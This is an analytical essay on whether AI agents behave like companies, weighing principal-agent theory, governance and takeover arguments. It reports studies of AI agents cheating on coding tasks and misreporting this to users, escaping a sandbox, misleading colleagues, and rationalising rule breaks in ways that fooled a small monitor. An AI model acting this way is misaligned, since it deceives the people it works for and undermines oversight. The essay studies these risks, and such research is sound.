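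*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example in which losses stay small. A mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 of gold and a one-third chance of finding $500, while slacking reverses the odds. With a fixed wage the miner slacks, and the owner can expect $1,000 at most. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. That is only $67 less than the expected value of the gold, even though the miner is perfectly rational.

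Two researchers searched this literature and consulted specialists before replying to Hanson. They argued that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose the miner also knows how to fake a large find, and the owner has never heard of the trick. The miner then slacks and collects the bonus every time, and the owner's expected profit falls to $900, less than without the bonus. A cleverer miner is more likely to think of such a trick, but a model in which the miner can only work hard or slack leaves out that possibility.

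They found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. They warned that small changes in assumptions can change a model's results, and that most models assume courts will enforce any contract. They thought Christiano's scenario does not need unusually large agency losses. AIs could earn ordinary profits from their work and later use that wealth against people's interests, which the models don't cover. Competition between AIs might limit those profits, since copying a capable AI is far easier than training another skilled worker.

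Hanson answered that people could make the same complaint about any theory, because every model leaves something out. Real principals often do not know what their agents can do, and he thought economists would have studied this ignorance more if it explained many failures. He put the burden of argument on those who believe AI is different.

Hanson is right that an agent's intelligence alone need not harm the principal. The mine owner loses money because of an action he did not foresee and cannot detect. But a large gap in ability makes such actions more likely, and the models provide little evidence about gaps of that size. The historical cases have the same weakness. The East India Company's directors lost control of officials who were far away but not much cleverer than the directors.

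An AI planner might be better placed than its requester to control an agent it builds. If the agent has roughly the same ability as the planner, the planner can foresee many of the agent's options. The requester may be unable to foresee what either of them might do.

### Corporations run by AIs

The planner would still face some of a founder's difficulties. Rauba and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents have the principal-agent structure that economists study, with a supervising agent as the principal and its subagents as the agents. Each subagent has information the supervisor lacks. The supervisor can't tell from a subagent's internal numbers what it will do, and may not see the reasoning behind its answers. To limit agency loss, Rauba and colleagues recommend remedies employers already use, such as better monitoring, rewards for results, and tests that distinguish reliable agents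 from those that only appear reliable.

Arbel and colleagues imagine AI managers with strong reasons to apply such remedies. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, but it could act only through a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant other AIs limited permissions, for example to spend a small sum or to act for one day.

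Suppose an AI that controls a company has to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another copy of the same model has been told to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul AI cannot be sure what the Copenhagen AI will do, so it might let it research car services to the airport and give it more authority only as trust grows. Human founders similarly share control with cofounders who agree with them and give a stock clerk very little control.

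A manager that trusted the wrong AI could lose the company's money, including the money that pays for the computing power it runs on. Arbel and colleagues expect this threat to make managers careful, and they expect careless companies to go bankrupt. The surviving companies would tend to pursue their managers' goals consistently.

This is a plausible reason to expect AI managers to keep good control of their subordinates. That control would protect the owners much less, because it would preserve the managers' own goals. Arbel and colleagues rely on the law to protect everyone else. A court could fine a company that caused harm, depriving its managers of resources they need, and could trace the company's actions to a human owner.

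Such a system would need records that do not yet exist. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an AI agent can now create others, including copies that persist and do their own work, without registering them or recording their legal authority. The person responsible already cannot keep up with one agent working at machine speed, and would have to supervise all the others too. The requester could be unaware of how many agents there are even if the planner controls them all.

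## Whether the limited harm done by companies is reassuring about AI

Large companies already do more than any owner or regulator can follow, and they mainly pursue profit, not human welfare. Some have done great harm, but none has come close to wiping out humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) used this record against the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk (x-risk), meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future. She thought that if this argument were sound, it would show that companies pose an existential risk too.

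Her objection also applies to the subagent argument. People create companies to carry out plans, and some companies have departed from their founders' aims and gained power. Anyone who expects much worse from the agents that AI planners propose has to explain why those agents would differ from companies.

### Three steps applied to companies

Grace criticises the argument that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that a world that fully satisfied those goals would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that the systems will be able to take control, either quickly or by slowly accumulating resources. Grace replaced the AI systems in this argument with corporations and found that nearly all the reasoning still applied.

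Companies pursue goals, but only loosely. Grace uses two thermostats to show how much the pursuit of a goal can vary. A simple one switches the heating on and off, while one that took every opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees would end up funding research and building a mining empire. A supermarket chain is somewhere in between, since it pursues profit but misses many chances to make it. Grace doubts that the market will push AI much closer to the second thermostat, because employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

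In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that the answer depends on the task. Driving across town needs no strange methods. But a system that reliably does something all of humanity has failed to do must, almost by definition, find new methods, and many of those involve gathering resources or manipulating people. They apply the same argument to an AI that only suggests plans, because they treat the AI and the people who carry out its plans as a single system pursuing a goal.

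The step about bad goals is harder to apply to companies. A world in which everything served one company's revenue would be dreadful, yet many people are glad that companies exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, which is that companies need people as workers and customers. Profit has been a tolerable goal largely because companies have had to serve people to make it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A person can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers earn money by supplying it, and because the buyer also earns money by working.

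Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could end this dependence without any sudden seizure of power. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, who would then have less influence as customers. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) considers such forecasts rather unlikely and criticises them for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. That criticism is fair, but the good record of companies comes entirely from a time when they needed people, so it cannot show what companies or AI systems would do once they no longer needed them.

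No company has been able to take control of the world, and few would gain by trying. Grace points out that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but it would take so much that the idea is laughable. The same is true of taking it over to sell groceries. Jenner and Treutlein add that a company contains only a small share of humanity, and that its members only partly share its aims and find it hard to coordinate. They expect AI to keep growing more capable because people will keep giving it harder tasks. If one party uses an AI to place election advertisements, for example, the other will want a better one.

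Grace foresaw replies like these. Companies may be safe because they are made of people, or because they aren't clever or consistent enough to be dangerous, but she answered that the argument about AI then has to mention those conditions. She is right, and including them narrows the argument. Capable agents with imperfect goals are not always catastrophic, so the danger must come from agents that lack the limits companies have. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she saw no case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

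### Governments as the fairer comparison

One reply to Grace was that the right comparison is with governments rather than companies, because the most powerful AI systems should pose the greatest danger and governments are the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people.

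This reply describes an imaginary sister Earth where nobody has ever formed a group larger than a family. If its people asked whether large organisations were safe, telling them only about companies would be a mistake.

The reply also weakens the evidence from companies themselves, because governments limit the harm companies can do. Some companies might keep nuclear weapons if they could, but no government would let them. The East India Company, which had an army and the power to tax, is the hardest case to reconcile with the reassuring view.

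Someone objected that governments are supposed to look after their citizens, while companies answer only to people with a stake in them. If anything, that makes the comparison more worrying, because governments have done more harm than companies despite having a better purpose. Still, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The writer thought it plausible, though not probable, that new technology would change this. The record of governments therefore suggests that companies have been fairly safe partly because governments had power over them, though it doesn't show that powerful agents end in catastrophe.

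### Employees who refuse

Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, lists limits on companies that AI might lack. The most obvious is that a company consists of people. Tobacco companies have behaved terribly towards outsiders, but their staff might still refuse to help turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips.

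*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports the idea that people refuse more than machines do. In the game it used, a player rolls a die ten times in private and reports the results, earning from one cent for a reported one up to six cents for a six. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to do the reporting. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Prohibitions on cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and the most effective ones named the exact task.

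Delegation also made the people giving the orders less honest. Around 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only about 15% chose complete accuracy when they set a machine's goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. In the subagent argument, a requester similarly states a goal and leaves the methods to a subagent. That distance may make it easier to accept methods the requester would be ashamed to use personally.

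The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer agents do sometimes refuse. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents negotiating with colleagues over work, describes one such refusal during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that had already escaped their restricted environment would not email a real person, because one judged that it was "likely unwanted contact or social engineering". Agents seem able to hold much stricter standards for dealing with people than with computers.

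A refusal also has less effect if the rest of the group can work around it. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents stopped writing to teammates who objected. The study covered 90 different teams of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and the structure made little difference to the gap between teams and single agents. Asking agents to review each other's work did not close the gap either.

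Colleagues can also give an AI agent an excuse for cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested coding agents that could cheat by writing special cases into their programs. After a message from a cheating colleague, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the colleague was silent. One told its user that it was following the team's established practice. Human employees make the same excuse, so this is evidence that AI teams share a human weakness, but it doesn't show that they are worse than people.

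Copies of an AI model that decide alike are poor checks on each other, because if one ignores a crime, the others will too. But if developers manage to train a model to report crimes reliably, every copy will do so, which no employer can achieve with people.

### Whom the law can punish

An executive who breaks the law for a company may go to prison, while most of the profit goes to shareholders. The Arbital essay gives the extreme example of murdering a rival's chief executive, which might benefit the company but would bring little gain to the people who took the risk. This gap between personal and company interests usually counts as agency loss, but here it protects the public.

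AI agents have no such personal stake. Nobody can imprison them, and it is unclear what fine or other punishment would matter to them. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, agents that knew someone was monitoring their chat were more likely to break an instruction about what to post (6.3%) than agents that did not (3.2%). This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the rule was trivial and the increase did not appear in every model, but it gives no sign that agents become more careful when watched, as people often do.

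Courts can still punish the people behind an AI if they can find them. Arbel and colleagues argue that finding them is difficult because AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. They propose A-corps, which AIs would run and people would own, to tie each action to a human. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) is more sceptical about treating AIs like companies. People ultimately make a company's decisions, and courts can hold its owners responsible if they use it for fraud. Giving AI a similar legal shield would make it easier for people to take risks at others' expense.

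### Rivals of equal strength

A company that tries to dominate everyone meets resistance from other companies, governments, trading partners and the public, who think about as fast and as well as its own staff. AI systems still face this limit, because several developers compete and governments can still act against any of them.

The limit could weaken if one system gained a large lead. If the best AI thought thirty times as fast as people and its nearest rival was two months behind, it would have the equivalent of five years to think before the rival caught up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI, described another way this could happen on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three leading models, the many agents would amount to only about ten independent minds, which would decide almost everything.

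A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's response was more hopeful. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword, yet no single soldier can take over a country, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. People may likewise get better at controlling AI, and use some AIs to restrain others. The commenter thought the main question was whether AIs would collude against people. Collusion is hard, as failed military coups show, but it might be easier for copies of one model than for military officers.

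One author replied that AIs might not need to collude. They could obey the law while the people who legally owned the economy found it increasingly hard to get what they wanted. The commenter thought this might still be better than life today, since people already live with companies that outsmart them. But even if people were comfortable, they would have little say over what happened next.

### Speed and teamwork

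AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence, which come from speed, numbers and better thinking. Companies come closest to the kind that comes from numbers. A thousand clerks can add up a long list much faster than one can, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before, and a company's decisions often work that way.

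Companies therefore react no faster than the people in them, and usually more slowly, which gives regulators time to respond. AI agents are already free of this limit on many tasks they can do entirely on computers. OpenAI took a week to trace the July 2026 attack to its own models. AI agents are not yet faster at work that depends on laboratories, deliveries or courts.

Adding people helps much less with strategy than with engineering. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could. But Garry Kasparov beat a team drawn from the rest of the world at chess, and a company that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than hire the best player available.

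A simple calculation shows why. Suppose people's ideas for a strategy score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and a company always picks the best one. The best of ten people's ideas would average 123, the best of a hundred 138, and the best of a thousand only 149. Even this overstates how well the company would do, because managers can choose only ideas they recognise as good. For example, when AlphaGo played its most famous move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, an expert commentator thought it was a mistake.

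AI systems can improve on this by thinking better individually, and copies can pass information to each other without the misunderstandings that slow people down. But coordination among AI agents is still uneven. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, teams running on GPT-5-mini did much worse than single agents because the model struggled with simple tasks such as sending emails in the right format. Poor coordination makes a company less able to carry out a harmful plan, but it can also prevent the people who notice the harm from stopping it.

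### Companies cannot redesign their employees

A company can train its staff but cannot change how their brains work. The Arbital essay observes that companies seldom try even the simpler ways to improve their thinking. Very few run internal markets in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be late, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Many attempts at reform only add bureaucracy.

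This limit keeps companies near human ability however long they last, but it is beginning to weaken for AI. Conitzer got an AI to train and improve a small language model, which shows that an ordinary user can already start the process. People still supply the computers and decide which systems to build, so AI systems do not yet improve themselves freely. If they did, the history of companies would offer little guidance, because no company has ever been able to make its members cleverer in this way.

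### Missions that screen and incentives that choose

Kokotajlo uses the comparison with companies differently. He led *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might develop, and in *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025) he tries to work out what the AI systems in that story would want. He compares them with two kinds of agent whose behaviour is familiar, a company with a humanitarian mission and a person with altruistic ideals.

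| | Company | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shapes it over the long run | The market | Natural selection | Developers trying different designs |
| What shapes it more quickly | Years of responding to incentives | Learning during life | Training |
| Slow decisions | Meetings and messages | Deliberate thought | Written-out reasoning |
| Stated goals | Mission and code of conduct | What the person believes about themselves | The developer's written principles |
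| Usual conduct | Rule out clear breaches of the mission, then seek profit, power or reputation | Rule out clear breaches of their ideals, then seek happiness, status, wealth or power | Unknown |

Kokotajlo's pattern, in the last row, differs from balancing two goals. Suppose a company whose mission is to improve health can choose among three products. The first scores 9 for health and 4 for profit, the second 3 and 8, and the third −10 and 12. A company that weighted both goals equally would choose the first, with a total of 13. One that followed Kokotajlo's pattern would reject the third as an obvious breach of its mission, then choose the second because it is more profitable than the first. The mission would prevent the worst outcome but not affect the choice between the other two products.

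Kokotajlo gives the example of a company that would stop all other work to help after a nearby disaster, but never gives to disaster relief elsewhere or prepares for the next emergency. Such a company may sincerely believe in its mission, and it can explain every decision as serving that mission, as OpenAI did with its restructuring.

An AI system could come to behave this way if developers train it to follow written principles while also rewarding it for completing tasks. Suppose its principles include serving humanity, and most of its training rewards research for the company that built it. If it stops to ask whether the research is good for humanity, it finishes less work. Training will therefore favour a system that is convinced by the company's story that the research is good for humanity, even if nobody intended this.

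Kokotajlo describes several ways such a conflict could end. The agent's stated goals might change openly. The words might stay the same while their meaning shifts, so that a misleading statement no longer counts as dishonest. The agent might avoid the subject, like an employee who says he stays out of office politics. It might adopt more convenient beliefs, like an engineer who decides that the army is ethical after getting a good job offer from a weapons manufacturer. Training might also fail to change the goals at all.

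He gives an 80% chance that such systems will prominently pursue different goals in different circumstances, and a 70% chance that they will prominently pursue a distorted version of the intended goals. He gives only a 25% chance to the written principles themselves. These are guesses, and the possibilities overlap. Eli Lifland, who also contributed to the forecast, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any specific prediction about an AI's goal is unlikely to be right.

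In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to behave in a certain way, such as recommending a larger reward later over a smaller one now, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The more training the model had received, the less it followed the principles and the more it twisted them to justify what it did. Another version, trained to comply with harmful requests, reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so help to combat racism.

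These justifications also misled a monitor, a second copy of the original model that checked whether answers followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly spotted a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll warn that developers often use small monitors because they are cheaper and faster.

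The experiment supports Kokotajlo's prediction that meanings can shift while the words stay the same, but it casts doubt on the protective half of his pattern. The model violated explicit principles, even though a screen should work best when principles are explicit. It may have done so because its training directly opposed the principles, whereas developers normally try to make the two agree. In the main version of the test, Howe and Carroll also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles, which encourages excuses. When they removed that question, excuses usually still increased with training, but less steadily.

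The agents in *Trilemma* fit the pattern better. They rarely invented facts, but they sometimes misled colleagues and described this to themselves as presenting the same facts more positively. Their task gave them little reason to do anything worse, so the study cannot show whether they would be as restrained under stronger pressure.

If Kokotajlo is right, simple tests will make a built agent look safer than it is. A test usually presents an obvious choice between right and wrong, where the agent's stated principles still affect what it does. Most real decisions are debatable, and in those the agent would do whatever its training had rewarded. Companies behave in much the same way, but the people in them can still recognise when a long series of defensible decisions has led to a result they do not want, and the outsiders a company depends on can withdraw their labour or money.
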